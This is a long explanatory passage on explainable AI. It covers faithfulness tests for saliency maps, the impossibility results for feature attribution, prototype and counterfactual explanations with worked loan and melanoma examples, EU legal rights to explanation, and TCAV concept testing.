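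The result comes from a single network that classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and a wider gap between methods doesn't prove that the new ranking is right. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a faithfulness score reported without a description of how the parts were removed. Most of the maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their test results differed substantially, so a map's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness.

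A related problem arises with text. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the usual tests can remove different amounts of information for different attribution methods, which unfairly penalises some of them. The paper proposes scores that correct for the expected loss.

### Retraining without the highlighted parts

One way to deal with strange images is to train the network on them. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark in which Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features from the images and retrained the model on the altered images. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed features carried useful information. Several attribution methods did about as well on this test as random rankings.

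The drawback is that retraining produces a different network. Suppose the melanoma app relies entirely on dark corners in the photos, and a map correctly highlights them. With the corners removed from every photo, the new network could learn to use the moles and become just as accurate. The test would then wrongly count against the map. Retraining measures whether other information in the data can replace what was removed, not whether the original network used it.

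If the map's highlights have one shape for melanomas and another for harmless moles, the new network can also learn to tell them apart by the shape of the blanked areas. Poolpol and colleagues report that filling these areas with a fixed value can distort evaluation results, and that this led researchers to develop more natural-looking replacements.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned. As Picard and colleagues describe it, Adebayo's team progressively replaced the network's weights with random numbers and, in a separate test, trained a network on random labels, which gave it nothing real to learn about the classes. Users can't learn much about the training from a map that hardly changes in these tests. Many gradient-based methods produced such maps, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence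 (XAI)* (2025). Some of these maps may work more like edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a photo without any knowledge of moles.

Researchers have since disputed how much this test proves. Passing it is not enough, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would also pass, by producing a completely different map for every set of weights.

A failed test is harder to interpret. Some methods multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, so a black background stays blank whatever the weights are. The maps before and after randomisation then share an outline, even if the scores inside it have changed completely. A random network also passes signals forward from the high-contrast parts of a photo. The result depends, too, on how the researcher measures similarity, since a noisy map looks different from almost anything when compared pixel by pixel. The test is best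 used as a warning, and a developer whose maps barely change should find out why before showing them to anyone.

### Planting a shortcut

A developer can also create a case where they know which part of the image the network uses. For example, they could darken the corners of every melanoma photo in the training set, leave the other photos alone, and train a network on the result. They then brighten the corners of new melanoma photos. If the network stops predicting melanoma, it was relying on the corners, and a faithful map should highlight them.

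That check is essential because the network might have learned to recognise moles anyway. It might also use both the moles and the corners, in which case the developer knows that the corners matter but not how much of the score to attribute to them.

A planted mark is usually small and has clear edges, so it is easy to show on a heat map. Real shortcuts, such as a camera's colour cast, can be harder to show. The developer also knows where to look for a planted mark, whereas a doctor who sees faintly highlighted corners may dismiss them as noise. A method that finds planted marks has passed a fair test, but only for that kind of shortcut in that kind of network.

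### Whether the tests agree

Two reasonable tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an app adds 3 points if at least one top corner of a photo is dark, and 2 points if the mole is dark. A photo with a dark mole and two dark top corners scores 5. One explanation highlights only the left corner, and another only the mole.

| | Left corner highlighted | Mole highlighted |
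|---|---|---|
| Score if only the highlighted part remains | 3 | 2 |
| Drop in score if the highlighted part goes | 0 | 2 |

Researchers call the test in the top row sufficiency and the one in the bottom row comprehensiveness. The corner does better on sufficiency and the mole on comprehensiveness, and both calculations are correct.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure called infidelity can each reverse the others' rankings. Infidelity measures how well the attribution scores predict the change in output when the input changes. They attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in what highlighting a feature means. It could mean that the prediction depends on the feature, or that the feature is enough to support the prediction, and a test can check only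 one of these at a time. This seems right, so a developer should decide what the highlights are supposed to mean before choosing a test.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to US credit denials. A lender must send a rejected applicant a notice giving the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors it considered. The official interpretation does not require any single method of choosing them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. The notices are supposed to deter discrimination and help applicants improve or correct their applications, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that both purposes affect what counts as an accurate reason.

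Sarpong and Commey report an experiment by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that ranked highest on one often ranked lowest on another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *DocXEval*. They applied 13 attribution methods and 17 measures to networks that read documents, and found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness measures. They judged two others, monotonicity and infidelity, unreliable. Before the comparison, they grouped the input into words and image patches so that every method scored the same units, and checked how different replacements affected the networks. Such careful preparation may remove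 some of the disagreement.

Occlusion scored highest for faithfulness overall. That result is a little circular, like CafGa's fidelity measure, because occlusion works by removing parts of the input, and so do many of the tests. Agreement between similar tests is also weaker evidence than agreement between different ones.

Another way to test a measure is to apply it where the right answer is known. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) degrades attributions and checks whether six measures score the originals higher. Two of the measures give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features. They scored the original higher only 32% and 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often list them beside measures that are, so a reader could easily mistake a more concentrated explanation for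 a more accurate one.

### Test scores, opinions and performance

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared mathematical scores for saliency maps with what people thought of the maps and could do with them. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps. Each of the 166 people in the analysis saw maps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation.

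Each of the 12 rounds covered a different class of object, such as ostriches. Participants saw three photos with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photos the network would get right. At the end they rated their trust and their satisfaction with the explanations. The researchers also calculated seven mathematical measures for the maps, including deletion and insertion.

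| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Wrong predictions about single photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Measures on which the method was best, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. They also made fewer wrong predictions about single photos, though only the difference from LIME was significant. Guided backpropagation scored best on most of the mathematical measures, but its maps looked much the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. A developer who chose the method with the most wins on these measures would have picked one that fails this basic check and wasn't the most helpful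 to users.

In two of the three groups, better deletion scores went with more accurate estimates, as did maps that stayed within the object's outline. For several other measures, better scores went with less accurate estimates, as insertion scores did in the LIME group. These associations rest on only 12 classes, so they could easily change with a different selection.

The way the maps were displayed may explain part of Grad-CAM's advantage. Its maps were laid over a clearly visible photo, while LIME showed the photo faintly and guided backpropagation didn't show it at all, although every group could see the original photo above the map. Every group was given maps, so the study can't show whether any of the methods helped. People were fairly satisfied with the explanations, even though they were wrong about more than a third of the photos and would have been wrong about half by guessing.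 Kares and colleagues suspect that lay people would do worse.

Performance in this task doesn't measure faithfulness either. A participant can guess that the network is good at recognizing ostriches because the map highlights the ostrich, whether or not the network relied on those pixels.

### Conflicting and deceptive explanations

Different methods can give different attributions for the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that researchers have studied it in detail for LIME and SHAP. A patient or loan applicant normally sees one explanation and cannot know that another method would have highlighted something else.

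Correlated features make the problem worse. If income and savings nearly always rise together, one network may rely on income and another on savings, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. An applicant could therefore get a different main reason after a routine retraining, even if the decision stayed the same.

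A company with several defensible explanations to choose from can show the one that is hardest to contest. It can also build a model designed to make the explanation method give misleading results. LIME and SHAP work by running the model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. A dishonest lender can train a detector to distinguish these inputs from real applications, then build a model that rejects women who actually apply but uses a harmless rule about savings whenever the detector flags an input as altered.

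Researchers have shown that a lender can hide a model's bias from an explanation method. The explanation then shows savings as the main factor, because the model relied on savings for most of the inputs the method tried. The lender's real decisions are still biased, so an auditor would find the bias by comparing outcomes for actual applicants. An explanation from a company that has a reason to hide something is poor evidence unless somebody independent can also test the model.

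### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Even an attribution that accurately reflects the model can fail to answer the user's most important question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline, or its average output over many baseline cases. A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

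Suppose a lender's model looks at how much of her credit limit an applicant uses, *u*, from 0 to 1. She uses half, and the baseline is 0. Two lenders have different rules:

- Lender A's approval score is 6*u*.
- Lender B's approval score is 10*u* up to *u* = 0.4 and 8 − 10*u* after that.

Lenders A and B both give her 3 points and the baseline 0. With only one feature, a complete method must attribute the whole difference to it, so credit use gets +3 for both lenders. But if she used slightly more of her credit limit, her score would rise with lender A and fall with lender B. Although the attribution is correct, she can't use it to work out whether using more or less of her limit would raise her score.

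The theorem extends this to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues consider how the output changes when one feature moves within some range around the current case. For any behaviour in that range and any attribution score, they show how to construct a model that has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't rule out any behaviour in that range.

They express this in terms of a test that has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the rate at which it recognises one of them, and sensitivity the rate at which it recognises the other, each in the worst case over all the models allowed. For any test based only on a complete and linear attribution:

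specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 50% on both, and always giving the same answer gets 100% on one and 0% on the other. No way of using the attribution is guaranteed to do better than these strategies.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the range in question, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple bends outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

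Bilodeau and colleagues' result is for the worst case, so it doesn't prove that attributions fail on the networks people train. They therefore ran experiments on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images, training ten networks on each. To get the true answer, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases, both at identifying which direction of change in a feature raises the output and at identifying which features the network is sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

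The image experiments are weaker evidence about how people use heat maps, because they treated each pixel as a feature, whereas most people look at whole regions. The loan example is closer to what people do with a list of factors. Scientists make the same kind of inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the overall survival result, which such values don't establish in general.

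Attribution methods remain reliable for some purposes despite the theorem. A complete method still correctly divides up the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, if that is what the user wants to know. All the common methods work for linear models. A plain gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes, because it depends only on the model's behavior near the input.

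For larger changes, a developer can run the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose they want to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%, and the output never changes faster than the pixel does. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, *n* random trials will detect this with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials give at least a 92% chance. For a watermark of ten pixels that can change together, the developer needs roughly 20,000 trials to get above 90%. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works only for someone who can say exactly which few features they are worried about.

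## Explaining by similar cases and by what would have changed the decision

Attribution methods score the parts of a single input. An app can instead show the user a second input for comparison, either a real case from the training data that resembles the user's or an altered version of the user's case that would have received a different decision. People need no special vocabulary to read either kind of explanation, but both depend on a measure of how close two inputs are, which the developer has to choose.

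### Retrieving the nearest training cases

Lipton's example of pointing to similar tumours to justify a tumour's label is easy to turn into software. For the melanoma app it takes four steps:

1. The developer runs the network on every training photo and stores the activation of one of the last layers. In ResNet-50 this can be a list of 2,048 numbers per photo.
2. The app runs the network on the woman's photo and takes the activation of the same layer.
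3. It calculates the distance between her list and each stored list, usually by squaring the differences between matching numbers, adding them up and taking the square root.
4. It displays the few closest photos with their confirmed diagnoses.

Comparing the pixels directly would work badly. A small movement of the phone changes most of them, so two photos of the same mole could differ more than photos of two different moles in the same position. Comparing the label scores in the last layer would also work badly, because it would retrieve any photo that scored similarly, whatever the mole looked like.

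The woman sees photos of real moles with their biopsy results, and if two of the five most similar moles were harmless, she has a reason to doubt a high score. But she can't tell why the app rated these photos as similar to hers.

The two toy networks from earlier, whose scores for the contrast in darkness between a mole (*a*) and the skin around it (*b*) always match, show how much this can vary. The first has the neurons max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*), and the second has max(0, *a* − *b*), *a* and *b*. Suppose the woman's photo has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, which scores 0.5, and the training data contain two photos:

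| | Mole, skin | Score | Distance in first network | Distance in second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo P | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Photo Q | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With the first network, the app would show her photo P, a paler mole on paler skin. With the second, it would show photo Q, which most people would probably also choose, since the mole is exactly as dark as hers. But the second network's score depends only on the contrast between mole and skin, and P is the photo with the same contrast as hers. The app would show Q because the second network's activation contains the darkness of the mole and of the skin separately, so the distance between photos depends on both, not just on the contrast.

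Photos that are close for a network may therefore look different to people, and their closeness may not reflect what the score depends on. In the app that relies on dark corners, the nearest cases might be photos of five melanomas of different shapes and colours, all from the clinic with the faulty camera. A doctor who looks for a medical feature that the five melanomas share will probably find one, even though the app relies on the dark corners.

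Two photos that look identical to a patient can also be far apart in the network's later layers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses changes to an image that people can barely see but that drastically alter a classifier's response.

The network also does not use the retrieved photos when it computes a score. All the training photos shaped its weights together, and retraining without the nearest one might leave the woman's score almost unchanged. Retrieval shows that her mole and these photos produce similar activations, but it does not test whether the photos caused the melanoma result. Researchers have compared similar cases with heat maps in trials with users, but a case can be useful to them even if it had little to do with the decision.

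### Networks that decide by comparing parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built the comparison into the network itself in *This Looks Like That*. Their design, ProtoPNet, compares parts of a photo with prototypes, which are typical parts it learned during training. A bird expert might similarly identify a bird by comparing its head and wing with those of known species.

The convolutional layers turn the photo into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length, and the developer links it to a patch of a real training photo so that people can see it. The network compares every cell with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity score for each prototype. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each label.

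Suppose one prototype comes from the ragged edge of a melanoma, and its best match in the woman's photo has a similarity of 4. The prototype has a weight of 1.2, so it adds 4.8 points to the melanoma score. A second prototype, from a melanoma with a blue-grey centre, matches weakly, with a similarity of 1. Its weight is 1, so it adds 1 point, which brings the score to 5.8. The app can draw a box around each matching part of her mole, put the training patch next to it and print the points.

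Training needs only a label for each photo, so nobody has to mark edges or centres by hand. Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy was comparable to that of a similar network without prototypes, and several ProtoPNets combined came close to some of the best networks of the time.

Unlike retrieved photos, the prototypes take part in the decision, and the points add up to the score. This is a considerable advantage over a post-hoc explanation. If the network had learned to rely on dark corners, one of its prototypes might well be a dark corner, and a developer could spot it before anyone used the app.

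The claim that one patch looks like the other is the weak point of this kind of explanation. The network computes similarity as a distance between lists of numbers and, as with a heat map, the user can't tell whether colour, texture or outline was responsible. A developer can test for colour by changing it in the photo while keeping the outline the same, then checking whether the similarity drops.

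The box can also mislead. Each convolutional layer mixes neighbouring cells, so by the last layer the numbers in one cell may depend on pixels well outside the corresponding square. A dark corner of the image could influence a match that the app displays as a patch of mole.

Later designs changed the shape of the prototypes. According to *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022), ProtoPNet uses single cells, Gen-ProtoPNet uses larger rectangles, and XProtoNet lets the position and size vary. A larger patch gives the reader more context, but also more properties that might explain the match.

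Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's reasoning as qualitatively similar to the way doctors and ornithologists explain a classification. The comparison seems fair in that the network also adds up evidence from parts of an image. But a doctor who says that two moles look alike can also say in what way, and ProtoPNet's explanations don't include this.

### The nearest case with a different decision

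A rejected loan applicant may care less about who else was rejected than about what would have got her the loan. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. The second statement is a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation gives different values for some of the inputs and states what the model would have output if only those inputs had changed.

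Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future. They argue that none of these requires a lay person to understand how the model works internally. They are also sceptical of simple local models such as LIME's, which trade off accuracy, ease of understanding and the size of the region where the approximation holds. Those limits are themselves hard to explain to a lay person.

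Counterfactual explanations have a background in philosophy, where on some accounts, knowing something depends partly on whether you would still believe it if the facts were different. If a woman trusts a man only because he is a Capricorn, then "if he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" correctly explains her trust, even though her reason is a bad one. Similarly, a counterfactual can correctly describe a lender's model even if the model is wrong about who repays loans.

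Because a counterfactual claims so little, its faithfulness is much easier to check than a heat map's. Anyone with access to the model can enter the changed values and look at the output, though this tests only that one altered input.

A counterfactual can be correct and still mislead an applicant. With the lender whose approval score rises with credit use up to 40% of the limit and falls after that, an applicant using 50% scores 3 points. If approval needs 3.5, the nearest counterfactual is that she would have been approved at 45%, which is correct. But if she sensibly goes further and cuts her use to 30%, she scores 3 again and the lender refuses her.

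### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues reverse the procedure for training a network: they keep the weights fixed and change the input. For an original input *x* and a desired output *y′*, they look for the altered input *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance from the original. The software solves for *x′*, increases λ to penalise a miss more heavily, and repeats both steps until the output is close enough to the target. A search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. The different solutions can also give the applicant alternatives.

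Suppose a lender uses this rule, with income in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 1.5

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the lender rejects her. She would score exactly 0 and pass with an income of 50 and the same missed payment, or with an income of 37.5 and no missed payments. Both explanations are true of the model, and the choice of *d* determines which one she receives.

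Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To get it for income, the software finds the median income in the data, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD makes the change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding absolute differences also tends to produce solutions that are easier to explain because they change only a few features.

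If the MAD is 1 for missed payments, the applicant's two options compare as follows:

| | Income 50, one missed payment | Income 37.5, no missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| MAD of income is 10 | 20/10 = 2 | 7.5/10 + 1/1 = 1.75 |
| MAD of income is 15 | 20/15 = 1.33 | 7.5/15 + 1/1 = 1.5 |

In the first row the lender would mention the missed payment, and in the second it would tell her only to earn £20,000 more. Her own details and the approval rule are the same in both rows. The only difference is how much other people's incomes vary. (If more than half of the people in the data have never missed a payment, the MAD of missed payments is zero and the formula breaks down, so the developer has to choose some other scale.)

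A poorly chosen distance measure can produce an impossible applicant. If the software adds up the squares of the raw changes, and nothing restricts the values, the nearest passing applicant has an income of about £30,130 and −0.59 missed payments. The software mostly changes the missed payments because one payment affects the score much more than a thousand pounds of income.

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. When they measured the size of a change by plain squared distance and restricted race to its two recorded values, the answer for one student was to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, which is not a possible grade. After they adjusted the distance for how much each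 feature varies, the answer for that student was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 instead of 18.3.

When race was restricted to its recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race, and a student could use it to contest a decision. But a counterfactual that does not change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the factors behind the decision. For the same reason, an applicant whose lender mentions only income may wrongly conclude that her missed payment did not count against her.

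### Keeping a changed photo realistic

The same search works on photos, but the result is usually useless as an explanation because people can't see how the altered photo differs from the original. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change that makes a network relabel an image was already known as an adversarial perturbation.

The large number of inputs helps explain why. A photo file typically stores 256 levels of brightness, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255. Suppose the gradient of the melanoma score averages 0.001 in size over the photo's 150,528 numbers. Shifting every number by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score would lower it by about 150,528 × 0.001 / 255 = 0.59, assuming the gradients stay the same over such a small step. A score of 0.87 would fall to 0.28, and nobody would notice the change in the photo.

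The statement "if these pixels had been very slightly different, the app would have said harmless" is true of the network, but the woman can't use it. Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that images altered this way lie just outside the space of real images. A counterfactual needs to be possible as well as close to the original, and in 2017 they thought counterfactuals for photos would need further research before anyone could rely on them.

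For tables of data, simple restrictions go a long way, such as whole numbers for missed payments and no negative values. No comparable list of rules defines a realistic photo, so developers use a generative model, which is a network trained to produce images. One common kind, *G*, turns a short list of numbers *z* into a photo. The software then searches over *z* instead of the pixels:

min over *z*, max over λ: λ(*f*(*G*(*z*)) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *G*(*z*))

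Moving *z* a little gives a slightly different but still realistic photo, perhaps with a paler mole or a smoother border. Another approach uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The software adds some noise to the woman's photo, then removes it while steering each step towards a lower melanoma score. With either method, she could see her own mole next to a version the app would classify as harmless.

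This explanation is much more natural than a heat map, but it relies on a second network, the generator. If most melanoma photos in the training data have dark corners, a generator trained on the same photos may well both brighten the corners and smooth the lesion's border. The doctor will notice the border, although the corners changed the score. A developer can separate the two effects by copying only the new corners into the original photo and running the classifier again.

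The generator may also fail to reproduce the original photo exactly, so some differences between the two pictures have nothing to do with the decision. If it has never learned to draw a rare feature that the classifier relies on, the search can't show the effect of changing that feature. With a network that computes named concepts on the way to its decision, a user can test a "what if" more directly by editing a concept, but an ordinary image classifier has no such step.

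### When following the advice does not help

Researchers call the steps a person can take to get a different decision "recourse." A counterfactual describes a different input to the current model, and it can fail as recourse in several ways.

Advice based on a counterfactual can stop working if the lender retrains the model. Suppose the applicant takes a year to raise her income to £50,000, but by then new data have changed the constant in the rule from 1.5 to 1.6. She now scores −0.1, and the lender rejects her again. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to small changes in the model because it only just passes. The lender could aim for a score of 0.2 instead and tell her to earn £55,000, which would also pass under the new rule. That advice is safer but harder to follow, and a large enough change in the model could still undo it. A contract could protect her by committing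 the lender to honour the original advice for a fixed period.

She may also be unable to make the change. A missed payment stays in her history until the lender stops counting it, and she cannot become younger. Wachter and colleagues therefore say that the choice of explanation should take into account which features a person can change.

Even when she can change the feature, other features may change with it, though the counterfactual assumes they stay the same. For example, people often get a large pay rise by changing jobs. If the lender also subtracts 0.3 points for less than a year with the same employer, a new job at £50,000 gives her a score of −0.3. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating some changes together, such as income and career, so that the explanation describes a realistic future. To do this well, the lender has to know how the features influence each other in real life,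 and it cannot learn this from the model.

Finally, a feature can change without changing the situation it is supposed to measure. The model may approve an applicant who reports a one-off gift as income, but she will be no more able to make next year's payments. Similarly, the app might have classified the mole as harmless if its border had looked smoother. The woman could get that result by taking a blurred photo, but the mole would be the same. In medicine, a counterfactual may help a doctor judge the app, but it is usually not advice about what the patient should do.

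### Showing several alternatives

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may require a change they can't make. Bove tested this idea with non-expert users in a laboratory for a doctoral thesis on explanation interfaces, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023). Participants imagined applying for a loan and saw counterfactual examples as a grid of cards. The thesis compares showing one example with showing several, and tests aids for comparison, including highlights on what distinguishes each example from the others.

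People who saw several examples understood better and were more satisfied. Bove claims only that the comparison aids look promising for users' satisfaction.

An earlier experiment in the thesis used a scenario about car insurance prices, with explanations that scored how much each feature contributed. Adding background information about the system and insurance, and letting people explore the explanation interactively, again improved understanding and satisfaction. Even an accurate list of feature scores evidently leaves out things that lay people need.

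The experiments measured understanding separately from satisfaction, which many studies fail to do. They measured it with questions about the explanations, such as what follows from an "if… then" statement, but didn't test whether participants could predict the model's decision about a new applicant. The participants also had no loan of their own at stake. The results support offering several alternatives, but they don't show how many are too many, or whether anyone would have followed the advice.

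### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and information about the consequences.

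In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and they proposed counterfactuals partly to fill that gap. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and how it reached its result.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU had ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Dun & Bradstreet told the woman that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment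 had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

"Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe what happened. The CJEU requires an explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. If the result of the real assessment differed from the result the company gave her, the company must explain the difference.

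The judges also ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the process is concise and intelligible enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse, so a lender with a deep network has the same duty as one with a simple points table.

In its judgment on credit assessments, the CJEU said that a court could find it clear enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. But people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "how they have been used". A lender that says only "with an income of £50,000 you would have passed" probably falls short, because the applicant would not learn that her missed payment also counted.

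The judgment also affects explanations by similar cases. An expert appointed in Vienna wanted the company to provide the formula, the woman's data and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. Such a list can contain other people's data. The CJEU decided that a company that believes the information includes protected data or trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access that would reveal a trade secret is incompatible with the ruling. The woman may therefore never see the evidence herself, but an independent body can check whether the company's explanation is true.

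Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in recruitment, education and credit assessment. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right would also apply when a loan officer relies on a score. It would probably not help the woman with the mole, since the Act deals with AI in medical devices mainly through a different list, Annex I.

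It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act shortly before that date, does not postpone Article 86, which suggests that the right already exists. But the amendment postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

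Article 111(2) limits the right even after that date. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act will generally bind its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender could keep using an older system without coming under Article 86. For now, a rejected applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR. That law may change too. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that a draft regulation amending the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

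## Finding human concepts inside a trained network

A counterfactual about a loan can include income and missed payments because those inputs already have names. The pixels in a photo of a mole and the activations a network computes from them have no such names. Concept methods search the activations for properties that people can name, such as a ragged border, and estimate how much each one affects the output. They work on ordinary networks as well as on models trained to decide through named concepts.

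### Testing a concept with examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user defines a concept by collecting examples of it, which takes little or no knowledge of machine learning. To find out whether the melanoma app responds to ragged borders, a dermatologist could proceed as follows:

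1. Collect photos of moles with ragged borders and a set of random photos. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 images from a search engine.
2. Run the network on all of them and record the activation of one layer.
3. Train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. This one separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the ragged moles, is the concept activation vector.
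4. For each melanoma photo, calculate how fast the melanoma score would rise if the activation moved slightly in that direction. This rate is the directional derivative.
5. Count the photos for which the rate is positive. Their share of the total is the TCAV score.

The rate for a photo *x* is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

where *a* is the photo's activation, *h* is the part of the network that turns it into a melanoma score, and *v* is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the layer has only two numbers, the vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one photo is (0.9, −0.3). The rate is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.3. If three more photos give 0.1, −0.2 and 0.5, three of the four rates are positive and the TCAV score is 0.75.

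The score ignores the size of the rates, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based tools, describes a version that averages the rates instead. That version gives 0.175 for these four photos.

A score of 0.75 means little by itself, because even photos with nothing in common produce a vector. If a meaningless vector were equally likely to give a positive or a negative rate for each photo, it would score 0.75 or more in 5 cases out of 16. Using more photos doesn't solve the problem, because melanoma photos may have similar gradients. One meaningless vector could then give positive rates for nearly all of them, and another for nearly none. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos. They accept a concept only if its scores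 differ consistently from 0.5, the average expected from directions unrelated to the label.

Some of TCAV's results on two widely used image networks were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. TCAV goes further than a probe alone, which can find information the network never uses, because a positive rate shows that the score responds when the activation moves in the concept's direction. But TCAV relies on gradients, so it describes only the effect of small changes, and the direction may not represent what the user had in mind.

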